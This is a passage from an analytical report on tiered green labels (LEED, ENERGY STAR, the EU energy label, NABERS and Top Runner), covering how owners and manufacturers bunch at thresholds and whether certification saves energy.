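The simulation also leaves out buildings that never certified, and every version keeps the lowest level. So it can't show how many owners would give up certification if that level disappeared, or how many would do more to qualify for a higher one. This makes the fall in total investment weaker evidence for having many tiers than it seems.

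### The move towards Gold

Flowers and colleagues found that the lowest level's share of new buildings certified under LEED 2.0 to 2.2 fell from 43% in 2004 to 8% in 2016. The average score rose from 33 points to 39. Silver's share stayed at roughly a third, while the shares of Gold and Platinum grew.

A tougher version of LEED replaced version 2.2 in 2009, so the buildings in this sample that finished in 2015 or 2016 had probably been under way for many years. Rysman and colleagues report that the median commercial project takes two years from registration to certification. The trade magazine Walls & Ceilings describes a rush to register before version 2.2 closed. The last buildings in the sample may therefore be unusually slow or complex projects, and their owners were working to old rules with newer, cheaper technology.

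Results under newer rules are mixed. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art LEED-NCv4 in the U.S.* (Pushkar, 2020) examined the first 60 new American buildings certified under LEED v4, which USGBC introduced in 2013. Only 11 reached Gold. The sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that stricter rules can reverse some of the rise in certification levels.

Gold is still the most common level overall. Sandoval and Prakash (2016), in *The Gold Rush*, found that 45% of certified buildings in the United States were Gold as of 2015. CommercialSearch's *How LEED Certification Fared in the Office Sector in 2025* (2026) reports that Gold's share was 50% among American offices certified in 2025, mostly under v4.

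| Buildings | Certified | Silver | Gold | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, LEED 2.0–2.2, 2004 (Flowers and colleagues) | 43% | 32% | 23% | 2% |
| New, LEED 2.0–2.2, 2016 (Flowers and colleagues) | 8% | 37% | 45% | 10% |
| All certified buildings as of 2015 (Sandoval and Prakash) | 14% | 33% | 45% | 8% |
| New, LEED v4, 2015–2019 (Pushkar) | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Offices, mostly LEED v4, 2025 (CommercialSearch) | 12% | 29% | 50% | 9% |

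The rows cover different kinds of building, so they don't form a single trend. The 2025 figures include office interiors and existing buildings as well as new ones. Repeat certifications can also distort each level's share. In CommercialSearch's *LEED Certification Stats for the Office Sector in 2023*, Gold makes up 60% of all awards but 48% of first-time ones.

### Are the higher scores real?

Flowers and colleagues used changes in the pile-up of scores at the thresholds to judge whether owners were building greener or just getting better at claiming points. The pile-up should have grown if symbolic adoption was behind the rise in certification levels, and the scores should have spread out if owners were doing more.

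The researchers drew a new curve for each year, using all the buildings certified up to then. The excess over the curve fell from 20% of the buildings certified up to 2004 to just under 10% of those certified up to 2010, then stayed about the same until 2016. Among buildings owned by for-profit companies, it fell from 24% to 9%. The researchers concluded that competition had produced a race to the top.

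The results fit that explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out others, such as the financial crisis or more cautious owners who wanted spare points. A cautious owner who claims 41 points instead of 39 reduces the pile-up, whether or not the extra points reflect real improvements. The figure for 2004 also rests on only 101 buildings, and nearly all of the fall had happened by 2010, so the later years add little support.

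A more basic problem with reading the pile-up as exaggeration is that the scores alone can't show whether the buildings were greener or had overstated how green they were. Matisoff and Noonan worked on both this study and a 2014 study of the same versions of LEED. In 2014 they counted the extra buildings at the thresholds as ones that the labels had made greener. In 2020 they and Flowers treated a similar excess as a sign of overstatement.

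The estimates of symbolic adoption at each level, which need similar care, are 21% for Platinum, 17% for Gold, 4% for Silver and 1% for Certified. The 1% figure is weak evidence about the entry threshold, which is where an owner who wants the cheapest possible label would stop. The researchers had no scores below 26, so they couldn't exclude scores around that threshold as they did at the others.

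Some owners may benefit from LEED without reaching even its lowest level. *Voluntary Standards and Ceremonial Adoption* (2023) examines projects that register for LEED. Registering lets owners claim an association with the standard at lower cost. A study of only certified buildings leaves out projects that register but never finish certification.

### When the law requires a level

A law in Howard County, Maryland, requires owners of some new buildings to seek LEED certification. The county's *LEED Certification Report 2024* (2025) lists two building permits that had to comply that year, one with a projected rating of Silver and the other Gold. Another 28 were exempt. Some local codes require a particular level. In *LEEDing Power Back to Communities through Green Building Codes*, Li argues against broad requirements such as "LEED Gold-Certified" because owners may earn the points in ways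 that don't serve local goals. Li would rather have codes require specific credits.

Laws that require a LEED level make the evidence harder to interpret. If a city requires Silver, many owners will do just enough to earn it, and scores will cluster at the Silver threshold. Some of those buildings will be greener than they would have been, but because of the law rather than the label's appeal. If more cities start to require Silver or Gold, the lowest level will also become less common, even if no tenant cares about LEED.

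This could matter a good deal for the studies above, because none of the three main ones separates buildings that had to certify from those that chose to. Governments owned 2,039 of the 4,486 buildings in Flowers and colleagues' sample. Private owners can face the same requirements, and certification can also bring them tax rebates or easier permits.

Laws are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In Matisoff and colleagues' sample, 36% of for-profit buildings reached Gold, compared with 41% of government buildings, and the pile-up at 39 points was about the same size in both groups. If rules for public buildings were the main cause, the two groups should differ more.

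### What a higher level costs and earns

A profit-seeking owner should choose Gold over Silver only if Gold brings in enough extra money to cover its added cost. Rysman and colleagues cite 2010 research which found that green-rated buildings rented for about 3% more per square foot than otherwise identical unrated buildings and sold for about 16% more. They also cite a 2011 study by Fuerst and McAllister, which found that higher certification levels earned larger premiums.

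These premiums don't prove that tenants pay for the label itself. Owners of larger buildings and buildings in high-rent areas tend to choose higher levels, so rents in a Gold tower may be higher partly because of its size or location. For this reason, Matisoff and colleagues warn against attributing price differences to LEED. They also report that rents tend to rise with LEED points. If tenants pay for points as well as levels, owners have less reason to stop exactly at a threshold.

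Certification also brings less benefit when more buildings nearby are certified, according to another study that Rysman and colleagues cite. The Real Deal's *How D.C. became the capital of green office buildings* (2025) reports that more than 71% of office space in Washington, D.C., is LEED-certified, and 53% of the certified properties are Gold or Platinum. An owner there who earns only the lowest level will hardly stand out.

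Estimates of the extra cost of each level vary widely. Corbett and Muthulingam cite a survey by the builder Turner Construction that put it at 0.8% for Certified, 3.1% for Silver, 4.5% for Gold and 11.5% for Platinum. On a building that would otherwise cost $20 million, moving from Silver to Gold would add $280,000, and moving from Gold to Platinum another $1.4 million. Rysman and colleagues cite estimates of 0.66%, 2.1%, 4.4% and 6.5% for the same levels, which make the step from Gold to Platinum much cheaper. A third study found no significant difference in cost between LEED buildings and comparable uncertified ones.

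If Turner's figures are roughly right, they help explain why Gold is so popular even though it is neither the cheapest level nor the greenest. Sandoval and Prakash interviewed the owners of 144 properties to find out why. Rysman and colleagues cite their finding that owners prefer a lower level when leases are short and high rents may not last. An owner with secure long-term tenants has more time to earn back the cost of Gold.

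Platinum seems to appeal to a different group of owners, often those with large headquarters or prominent towers. As a result, it accounted for 9% of the office projects certified in 2025 but 16% of their floor area. CommercialSearch gives the scores of three such projects, all at least four points above the threshold of 80. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that some Platinum owners want more than the minimum, or at least a safe margin. Platinum is harder to reach under LEED v5, so if cost keeps most owners at Gold, Platinum's share should fall as more buildings certify under the new rules.

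## Do buildings with higher green ratings use less energy?

LEED-certified buildings seem to use slightly less energy than other buildings, but researchers have not found that energy use falls steadily from Certified to Silver to Gold to Platinum. The best before-and-after study found no clear energy saving from certification. This is partly because LEED awards points for many things besides energy, and the total score doesn't show which points a building earned.

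### Two kinds of Gold

*Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2021) breaks down the 110 points available under LEED's 2009 rules for existing buildings. Energy accounts for 35, the building's site for 26 and water for 14. The other 35 cover materials, indoor air, innovation and local priorities. A building can earn up to 15 points for alternatives to driving to work, nearly as many as the 18 for energy efficiency. Owners can also earn up to six of the energy points without reducing consumption, by using renewable energy or buying green power.

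Consider three invented buildings that all meet LEED's prerequisites:

| Building | Energy points | Other points | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 60 | Gold |
| B | 8 | 52 | 60 | Gold |
| C | 25 | 15 | 40 | Certified |

Buildings A and B have the same green rating, although B's owner earned most of the points in categories other than energy. A tenant who cares only about energy would be better off in C than in B, even though B is rated two levels higher.

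Owners have a good reason to choose cheap points over ones that save energy. Clay and colleagues estimate that a typical LEED retrofit takes 8 to 28 years to pay for itself through lower energy bills alone. An owner two points short of Gold will look for the two cheapest points, and one of them may come from hiring a LEED-accredited professional.

### Sixty federal buildings, before and after

Clay and colleagues studied 60 buildings that the US government had retrofitted and certified. They matched each one with five uncertified federal buildings of similar size and past energy use, then compared how energy use per square foot changed in the two groups. They had at least four years of data from before and after each building registered for LEED.

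Energy use fell by 3.0% more in the certified buildings than in the matched buildings. The true effect could plausibly range from a 12% reduction to a 6% increase, so a worthwhile saving is still possible.

Both groups had been using less energy since about 2010, when the government was pressing all its agencies to save. The difference might have been larger for a private owner whose neighbours weren't trying to save energy. But Clay and colleagues cite a similar analysis by Qiu and Kahn of commercial buildings in Phoenix, which also found no effect.

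The energy points did predict energy use. Certified buildings whose energy score was one standard deviation higher used 12.6% less energy after certification. A standard deviation, which measures the typical spread between buildings, is about 8 points out of 110 here. If that pattern held for the invented buildings, A and C would use about a quarter less energy than B.

Buildings with a water score one standard deviation higher used 6.3% more energy. Clay and colleagues think that agencies with fixed budgets spent money on saving water that they would otherwise have spent on saving energy. Another possible explanation they mention is that sensor taps and electric hand dryers use power. The water result is the less robust of the two because it loses statistical significance when the data start in 2000 instead of 1990.

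There were too few buildings at each level for the study to say whether Gold beats Silver.

### Why other studies found more, or nothing

Other estimates range from no saving at all to 39%.

| Study | Certified buildings | Energy counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay and colleagues | 60 federal retrofits | All energy used on site | Matched buildings, before and after | 3% less, could be chance |
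| Newsham and colleagues | 100, data volunteered by owners | All energy used on site | Matched buildings in a national survey | 18–39% less |
| Scofield (2009) | 35 offices from the same 100 | All energy used on site | The same matches, weighted by floor area | 4% less, could be chance |
| Asensio and Delmas | Los Angeles, 2005–2012 | Electricity only | Buildings matched on 12 characteristics | 30% less |
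| Ten-city study (2021) | 551 offices | Energy on site, and fuel burned to supply it | Other offices in the same city | 11% less on site, 7% less fuel |

The second and third rows use some of the same buildings. Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009), whose work the National Academies summarise, gave every building equal weight. The physicist John Scofield objected that this average is unrelated to the buildings' total energy use. Suppose a 10,000-square-foot LEED building uses half as much energy per square foot as its match, and a 490,000-square-foot LEED tower uses the same amount per square foot as its match. The average saving per building is 25%, but together they save only 1%.

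*Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (Scofield, 2009) found that 35 LEED-certified offices used 30% less energy than their matches when each building counted equally, but only 4% less when buildings were weighted by floor area. Twelve of the offices, with 68% of the floor area, used more energy than their matches. The area-weighted average is surely the right one for carbon emissions. The equal-weighted average is more useful to an owner estimating the odds of a lower bill, but owners volunteered the data in this sample, and those with embarrassing bills had little reason to take part.

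Studies also differ in where they measure energy. Site energy is what a building's meters record. Source energy adds the losses in producing and delivering it, which are large for electricity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 3.14 units of source energy for each unit of electricity in 2016, and 1.05 for each unit of gas. An office that uses 50 units of each has a site total of 100 and a source total of about 210. If a greener design cuts gas to 30 units but raises electricity to 57, site energy falls by 13% while source energy stays at about 210.

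In *Energy performance of LEED-certified buildings from 2015 Chicago benchmarking data*, Scofield and Doane (2018) found that LEED buildings used about 10% less energy on site but no less source energy. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified U.S. Office Buildings* (2021) covered many more buildings and found slightly more favourable results for LEED. Its data came from ten cities that require owners to disclose their energy use, so the sample was not limited to owners who volunteered their data. LEED offices used 11% less site energy and 7% less source energy than other offices. They saved a lot of gas and other fuel, but no significant amount of electricity.

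That makes the Los Angeles result hard to explain. Asensio and Delmas (2017), in *The effectiveness of US energy efficiency building labels*, counted only electricity and still found that LEED buildings used 30% less. The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The researchers matched LEED buildings with uncertified ones on age, size, rent and nine other characteristics, but Los Angeles had few uncertified towers as large and modern as the LEED ones, so some of the matches were poor. They also didn't match buildings on past energy use, so some of the 30% difference may have existed before certification.

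Clay and colleagues' before-and-after design is the strongest of these for judging what certification changed. The ten-city study is better for describing how much energy LEED offices generally use. The two studies' results are compatible because Clay and colleagues couldn't rule out a saving of 11%.

### Does a higher level save more?

Analyses of the same volunteered data have reached different results on this question too. According to the National Academies, the New Buildings Institute's original 2008 analysis, commissioned by USGBC, found that Certified buildings used 26% less energy than the national average, Silver buildings 32% less, and Gold and Platinum buildings 45% less. Newsham and colleagues compared 100 of the 121 buildings with individual matches and found no significant link between certification level and energy use. Only 27 of the 100 were Gold or Platinum, so they could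 easily have missed a real difference.

Larger samples provide some evidence that Gold buildings use less energy. In the ten-city study, only Gold offices used significantly less source energy than uncertified ones. Platinum offices did no better than Gold, but Platinum buildings are rare, so a real advantage would be hard to detect. Like most of this research, the comparison covers a single year, and Gold offices may have been better buildings to begin with.

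The link between points and performance is even weaker for individual buildings. The ten-city study compared each building's measured energy savings with the savings expected from its energy-efficiency points. The points explained less than 1% of the variation in measured savings among new buildings and 8% among existing ones, perhaps because an existing office earns these points from its metered energy use, while a new building earns them from a simulation.

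Together, the new buildings saved only 11% less site energy than their designers had projected. So the simulations were roughly right about the group but almost useless for identifying which buildings would perform well. Tenants' habits and poor maintenance can undo a good design. In *No Evidence LEED Building Certification is saving Primary Energy*, Scofield points out that design teams also have a reason to exaggerate savings. They earn points for the gap between their design and a baseline building, and they model both.

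### Efficient before the label

ENERGY STAR certification for buildings relies on measured energy use, not simulations. The EPA scores a building's energy use from 1 to 100, adjusting for how people use the building, and buildings that score at least 75 can apply for the label. The label has a single level, so it serves here only as a comparison.

ENERGY STAR advertises that certified buildings use 35% less energy than their peers on average. An independent study found that 138 large American offices with ENERGY STAR, LEED or both used 25% less energy per square foot than matched offices with neither (Lewis, Michaels and Deng, 2018, *Comparison of energy data for green-certified and non-certified buildings*).

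The label probably caused little of that difference. Brolinson, Palmer and Walls (2022), in *Does Energy Star Certification Reduce Energy Use in Commercial Buildings?*, followed more than 4,100 offices and found that rents rose by 3.6% after certification while utility spending didn't change. That comparison would miss savings from upgrades made before applying, but the researchers also looked for upgrades made to obtain the certificate and found none. They conclude that the programme mostly certifies buildings that were already efficient.

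This selection effect also casts doubt on single-year comparisons of LEED buildings. Of the 60 LEED offices that Lewis and colleagues studied, 42 also had the ENERGY STAR label. Asensio and Delmas thought efficient buildings were unlikely to get certified without further investment, because the programmes' requirements are so specific. Brolinson and colleagues' evidence suggests otherwise, at least for ENERGY STAR.

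### Rating the meter in Australia

Australia's NABERS (National Australian Built Environment Rating System) awards tiered energy ratings based on metered use. An accredited assessor takes 12 months of an office's energy data, adjusts them for factors such as climate and opening hours, and awards up to six stars. Water, waste and indoor environment are rated separately, so an owner can't offset high energy use by saving water. The energy rating expires after a year.

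A new building has no energy bills to assess. Its developer can sign an agreement to reach a certain star rating, advertise that target, and then use a year of data to prove the building met it after tenants move in.

NABERS makes symbolic adoption much harder, because paperwork alone can't reduce a meter reading. Repeated ratings would also detect any decline in performance after certification. Clay and colleagues found a possible sign of such a decline in the federal buildings they studied. Energy use rose between the year in which owners usually collected data for LEED and the first certified year, although the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

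Metering energy use doesn't remove selection, as ENERGY STAR shows. NABERS stars may still give owners of weaker buildings more to aim for. An American office with a score of 40 is far from earning ENERGY STAR's only label, while an Australian owner can advertise an extra half star. However, Australian law requires owners of most large offices to disclose a NABERS rating when they sell or lease, so the scheme is partly compulsory. If ratings rise, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the half-star steps and how much to poor performers being unable to opt out.

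### What LEED version 5 asks of Platinum

USGBC has dealt with part of the substitution problem at the top level. Buildings' *Best Practices for Navigating the New LEED v5 Reality* lists what a Platinum design now needs besides 80 points:

- little or no burning of fuel on site
- energy use at least 15% below the latest energy code
- renewable sources for all of the energy used on site
- at least 20% less embodied carbon, meaning the emissions from producing the building's materials

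DCS Design's *Preparing for LEED v5* lists the first two as five points for electrification and eight for energy efficiency. Under the 2009 rules for existing buildings, an owner could in principle have reached the 80 points needed for Platinum with 8 for energy and 72 of the other 75. A new building can no longer reach Platinum in a similar way.

Buildings like B can still earn Silver or Gold. BuildingGreen's *LEED v5* confirms that electrification is required only for Platinum. According to USGBC slides, every project must now forecast its operating emissions to 2050, which may prompt some owners to plan better, but the forecast doesn't commit them to anything.

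Even at Platinum, the efficiency requirement for a new building applies to its design. BuildingGreen reports that teams can now earn efficiency points more easily without a simulation. That leaves less room for optimistic modelling, but a list of efficient equipment doesn't show how much energy the building uses. The renewable energy requirement changes where a building's energy comes from, not how much it uses. Together with electrification, it should still cut emissions, arguably the more important goal, and emissions from all-electric buildings will fall further as power grids get cleaner.

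The stricter top level could also make some buildings worse. An owner with a gas boiler and plans worth 82 points would have earned Platinum under the old rules. The same building now gets Gold, which takes only 60 points, so the owner could drop 22 points' worth of improvements without losing the rating. Researchers could check for this by counting how many Gold buildings score close to 80 under version 5. This will take time, because Buildings expects projects under versions 4 and 4.1 to dominate for several years, and each new building must then run for a year before anyone can compare its energy bills with its rating.

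## How do manufacturers respond to energy efficiency labels?

Appliances are easier to study than buildings. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use before anyone buys it, and American manufacturers must report the result whether or not the model has a green label. Researchers can therefore study uncertified products too, whereas the LEED scores leave out uncertified buildings. Manufacturers build to label thresholds very precisely and redesign their products quickly when a threshold moves. But they seldom do much more than the label requires, so the label's effect depends heavily on how often its owner raises the requirement.

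### Refrigerators that just qualify

For most of its history, ENERGY STAR has had a single level for products, as it has for buildings. For large appliances, the EPA usually sets the threshold a certain percentage below the federal limit on energy use, which varies with a model's size and features. In 2003, a refrigerator with a legal limit of 600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year could use up to 540 kWh and earn the label. The EPA cut that to 510 kWh in January 2004 and to 480 kWh in April 2008.

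In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the American market from 2003 to 2011. Most models just met either the legal minimum or the ENERGY STAR threshold, and each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds. Few models went well beyond the threshold unless the EPA had announced a stricter one.

It is hard to tell from LEED scores whether owners improved their buildings to reach a threshold or stopped improving them once they reached it. The refrigerator data are more helpful because the threshold moved twice and the cluster of models moved with it. Better technology alone is very unlikely to have produced clusters at exactly 15% and then exactly 20%. The label clearly changed designs, but this doesn't show that it made the average refrigerator more efficient.

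A certified refrigerator can use more electricity than an uncertified one. Suppose a large model has a limit of 700 kWh a year and uses 560, while a small one has a limit of 450 and uses 400. Under the 2008 rules only the large model earns the label, because its use is 20% below its limit and the small model's is only 11% below. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde 2014) reports that such cases are common. On average, however, models certified under the 2008 threshold used 504 kWh a year and never-certified models used 615, even though the certified models were slightly larger and more of them had ice makers.

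Air conditioners bunched at their thresholds much as refrigerators did. Clothes washers and dishwashers followed their thresholds less closely, and in later years many certified washers exceeded theirs. Houde suspects this is because the thresholds for these machines combine energy and water use, which makes it harder to design a model that only just qualifies.

### What the label adds to the price

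Houde estimated the label's effect on refrigerator prices in three ways. The first used the stricter threshold of April 2008, which removed the label from 1,193 of the 2,752 models sold by one large retailer. The second used a small group of models that lost the label in January 2010 because their makers had understated their electricity use. The third compared 50 pairs of refrigerators that differed only in electricity use and certification.

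All three methods gave a premium of 1% to 6%. That matches Houde's earlier estimate that buyers would pay $16 to $75 more for the label itself, or 1.2% to 5.7% of the average price.

Each method has a weakness. In 2008 other refrigerators became more expensive, rather than the decertified models suddenly getting cheaper, and a recession was under way. The 2010 event surprised manufacturers, which makes it a better test, but the affected models also had to display higher electricity figures. The pairs separate the effect of the label from that of electricity use, but there are only 50 of them.

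Houde seems to go too far in concluding that manufacturers and retailers keep most, if not all, of the value of the energy savings. The refrigerators in a pair differed in electricity use by about 80 kWh a year, which Houde values at roughly $100 over a refrigerator's life. The more efficient model's markup was 1 to 3 percentage points higher, or $10 to $30 at the average price of $1,000. Buyers therefore seem to keep a good part of the $100, depending on how much more the efficient model costs to make.

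### Buyers who look only for the star

The compulsory EnergyGuide label already gives each refrigerator's electricity use and an estimated running cost, so the ENERGY STAR label only offers buyers a simpler version of the same information.

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used about 137,000 purchases to estimate how many buyers weigh running costs and how many rely on the ENERGY STAR label. Buyers who weigh running costs should choose differently where electricity is expensive, while those who rely on ENERGY STAR should react when a model loses the label, even though the machine is the same.

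| Household income | Weigh running costs | Rely on ENERGY STAR | Ignore energy use | What those relying on the label would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are in addition to the value of expected energy savings. Some buyers may enjoy owning a green product, or assume that a certified refrigerator is better in other ways. Houde inferred the three groups from a statistical model rather than asking buyers what they looked at, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

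Buyers who rely on the label treat a refrigerator that uses 35% less energy than the legal limit the same as one that uses 20% less. Only buyers who look at running costs can reward a manufacturer for going past the threshold. If the label leads some of those buyers to stop using the EnergyGuide figures, it makes very efficient models less profitable.

### Would refrigerators be worse without ENERGY STAR?

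Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, simulated the American refrigerator market without the ENERGY STAR label. Manufacturers offered more models that only just met the legal minimum for efficiency, but they also offered a few that were far more efficient than ENERGY STAR required. The second change was large enough to raise the overall efficiency of the models on offer, and consumers were also better off.

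This result depends on enough buyers caring about running costs when there is no label. It also depends on the market and the threshold, since Houde found that the label can improve welfare when energy is cheap or the requirement is very strict.

A simulation in the 2022 article gives a reason to doubt that removing the label would save energy. It keeps the label but adds a licensing fee that manufacturers pay for each certified refrigerator, which the first Trump administration had proposed to fund the scheme. With a $50 fee, the least and most efficient models both become more common, much as they do when the label is removed. But very efficient models save little energy if few people buy them, and under the fee the market share of certified models falls by 7% and the average refrigerator sold uses 13 kWh more a year.

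A $10 fee would do much less harm. It would increase each refrigerator's electricity use by less than 2 kWh a year. It would also raise about $65 million a year from refrigerators alone, more than the roughly $57 million a year the government spent on the whole programme from 2008 to 2011. Consumers would bear nearly all of the cost.

These simulations show that a one-level label can crowd out the most efficient products, but they aren't enough to conclude that ENERGY STAR has increased energy use.

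### Moving the threshold, and adding a second one

In 2008, a stricter threshold removed the label from 1,278 of the 2,524 refrigerator models on the American market. About half of all models had been able to carry the label, so it no longer identified the best ones. The EPA usually announces such a change a year ahead. Manufacturers introduced qualifying models during this notice period and discontinued the old ones after the new rule took effect. A LEED building, by contrast, keeps its certification level when the rules get stricter.

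Manufacturers may have had some of the better designs ready before the announcement. When the EPA decides whether to tighten a requirement, it considers the share of products that already qualify and the available technology. A company that launches a much more efficient refrigerator therefore gives the EPA a reason to raise the threshold. Houde mentions research suggesting that firms hold back innovations to avoid this, and the American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* raises the same concern. The speed of the 2008 response fits this explanation, but a year may also be enough time to add insulation and a better compressor.

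A labeling program can also reward better products by adding a second tier. The EPA began experimenting with extra tiers in 2011, and some products can now earn "Most Efficient" recognition above the ordinary label. In the models of tier choice described earlier, an upper tier should lead some firms to make more efficient products without leading others to make less efficient ones, as long as the ordinary label keeps its value. The upper tier should matter most for buyers who rely on labels, since other buyers could already compare running costs.

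Houde's data on the refrigerators offered across the whole market end in 2011, and the analysis covers only the ordinary label, so it can't show whether this happened. To find out, researchers would need to check whether a new cluster of models appeared at the Most Efficient threshold, and whether those models came from the group that had previously just met the ordinary one.

Thresholds set relative to the legal limit can also weaken when that limit is loosened, even if the percentage stays the same. In June 2026 the Department of Energy announced a proposed rule to end appliance mandates that it says raise costs and restrict choice (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). If the limit for a refrigerator rose from 600 to 700 kWh, a label requiring 20% less would allow 560 kWh instead of 480. The label's owner would have to raise the percentage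 to keep the requirement at 480.

### A gas-powered alarm clock

Bunching in reported figures shows real improvement only if the figures are accurate. Until 2010, ENERGY STAR mostly accepted manufacturers' claims without checking them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the certification process by setting up four fake companies and submitting 20 products that didn't exist.

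ENERGY STAR certified 15 fake products that GAO had submitted through fake companies, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010). They included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air cleaner" pictured as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real firms found two of the fake companies on the ENERGY STAR website and asked to buy their products.

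Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials contacted the outside body about two of them and rejected both. For the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the fake company saying that the product met the safety standard. They hadn't answered the fourth application when the investigation ended.

The audit shows that a dishonest firm could easily have obtained the label, but it didn't measure how many firms did. GAO didn't test the checks made after products went on sale, which included tests of popular products and complaints from competitors. Competitors did catch some violations. The refrigerators that lost the label in January 2010 lost it after a rival company reported them. But GAO pointed out that these checks begin only when people may already have bought the product.

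The EPA was already planning to require independent tests before certification in most product categories, and it moved to third-party certification after the audit. Houde describes the current process as a hybrid in which some manufacturers can still submit a list of qualifying products, while the American Action Forum says that every category requires third-party testing or inspection. Manufacturers objected to the extra burden. Certification had cost them almost nothing under the old system because they already had to measure energy use for the EnergyGuide label.

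### ENERGY STAR in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to end Energy Star, and more than 1,000 manufacturers, building owners and small businesses signed a letter asking the EPA to keep it. Congress then required at least $33 million in spending on the programme for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, Facilities Dive reported.

The ENERGY STAR programme is moving from EPA to the Department of Energy. The two agencies agreed on the move in March 2026 and released a transition plan on August 28. The transfer will be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's status page, *ENERGY STAR*. Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, reports some optimism about the department's ability to run the programme.

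Its funding after that is less clear. The department's budget request for 2027 had no line for ENERGY STAR, according to Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE’s Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform* (2026). A House committee proposed about $33 million but would still send it through the EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*. An advocate says in The Public's Radio's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* that staff losses had already slowed the certification of new products by early 2026. If the same shortage delays revisions to the label's criteria, more products will keep the label and it will be a weaker sign of efficiency.

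### Europe runs out of letters

The European Union's energy label shows what happens when the grades in a tiered scheme don't keep up with the products on the market. Because the label is compulsory, it can't show which firms would volunteer for a grade.

The EU energy label originally ran from A to G. Refrigerators improved, the EU banned the least efficient ones, and eventually most models were in the top class. Manufacturers didn't want the EU to tighten the whole scale, because that would have turned existing A products into Bs and Cs. The EU instead added A+ and A++ for refrigerators, and later A+++.

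By 2014 an ordinary new refrigerator had to reach at least A+ to be legal. The printed scale still ran down to D, so a shopper could easily mistake a refrigerator in A+, the lowest class still allowed, for one of the best. Part of the improvement that crowded models into the top classes therefore came from the legal minimum rather than the label.

The grades influence buyers. Houde cites a 2006 study by Sammer and Wüstenhagen in which people said they would pay more for an A rating than the energy savings were worth. Adding the grades A+, A++ and A+++ seems to have weakened this effect. In a German choice experiment with televisions, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) found that energy ratings mattered less to people when the scale ran up to A+++ than when it ran from A to G. People apparently see less difference between A+ and A+++ than between C and A.

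The EU returned to a plain A to G scale in 2021, as Ansink and Klapwijk note, and the revised tyre label has five classes instead of seven. For appliances, the EU tried to leave the top class empty at first to give manufacturers something to aim for. Most refrigerators fell into the lower half of the new scale, including many previously rated A++. This spread the products out again, although the refrigerators themselves had not changed. Researchers measuring improvement across the changeover therefore have to use electricity consumption, not grades.

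Another German experiment, by Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), suggests that the new scale makes top-rated refrigerators more attractive to buyers than the old one did. Like the television experiment, it measured what people said they would choose. Sales figures would be better evidence, but manufacturers replaced models around the time the scale changed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new letters with the effect of the new products.

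EU rules now provide for another rescaling once about 30% of the units sold in a category are in class A, or half are in classes A and B combined. A fixed trigger makes revisions harder to postpone, but it also lets manufacturers see roughly what share of sales can reach the top classes before their products lose the A rating.

### Home certificates and generous assessors

Energy certificates for homes use similar grades, but a factory-made refrigerator goes through a standard test, while an assessor inspects a home and calculates its grade from its features. In Ireland, owners must have a certificate when they sell or let a home. A home that needs 149 kWh per square metre a year is rated B3, and one that needs 151 is rated C1.

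Collins and Curtis (2018) found that more Irish homes than expected score just on the better side of the boundaries between energy grades. Some owners may have added insulation until they reached the grade they wanted. Some assessors may have chosen the more favourable figure when a wall's construction was uncertain, perhaps because the owner was paying them and wanted a better grade.

Telling these explanations apart requires records beyond the distribution of scores. If real improvements caused the bunching, it should be strongest in homes with recent building work and weak in the rest. If lenient assessors caused it, the excess of homes just inside the better grade should be concentrated among certain assessors, and it should shrink when a second assessor rates the same homes without knowing the first result. Both probably contribute. A generous rating near a boundary is usually a small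 error in measured energy performance, but it still misleads a buyer who sees only the letter.

Grades can also improve when neither the building nor the assessor has changed. *EPC Mirage* (2026) examines a June 15, 2022 revision to the British method for rating buildings. The revision sharply reduced the carbon emissions assumed per unit of grid electricity, because power stations had become cleaner. Suppose a building uses 100,000 kWh of electricity a year and the assumed emissions fall from 0.5 to 0.2 kg per kWh. Its calculated emissions drop from 50 tonnes to 20, and its rating improves even though it uses the same amount of energy.

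The lower figure fairly describes the building's emissions, but it isn't evidence that the owner did anything. A study that counted better ratings after June 2022 would therefore overstate what owners had achieved.

### Letting the best product set the target

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, deals with outdated thresholds more directly. The government bases each target on the most efficient product in a category, allows for expected technical progress, and gives all large manufacturers some years to meet it. The programme is compulsory, so it serves only as a comparison for voluntary labels.

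Under Top Runner, a manufacturer has to meet the target on average, weighted by sales. If the target for a type of refrigerator is 300 kWh a year, a company can sell equal numbers of models that use 250 and 350. Selling models that use far less than 300 kWh lowers the company's average further, which gives it a reason to beat the target that a one-level label doesn't. The rule also lets inefficient models stay on sale, so Top Runner improves average efficiency more than minimum efficiency.

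Japan's economy ministry reported that the electricity use of refrigerators fell by 55% between the 1998 and 2004 fiscal years, compared with the 31% or so it had expected. The ministry's figure has no comparison group, and refrigerators were improving elsewhere too. Japan also replaced its refrigerator test in 2006 because the old one understated consumption in real kitchens, so some of the improvement may have appeared only in laboratory tests.

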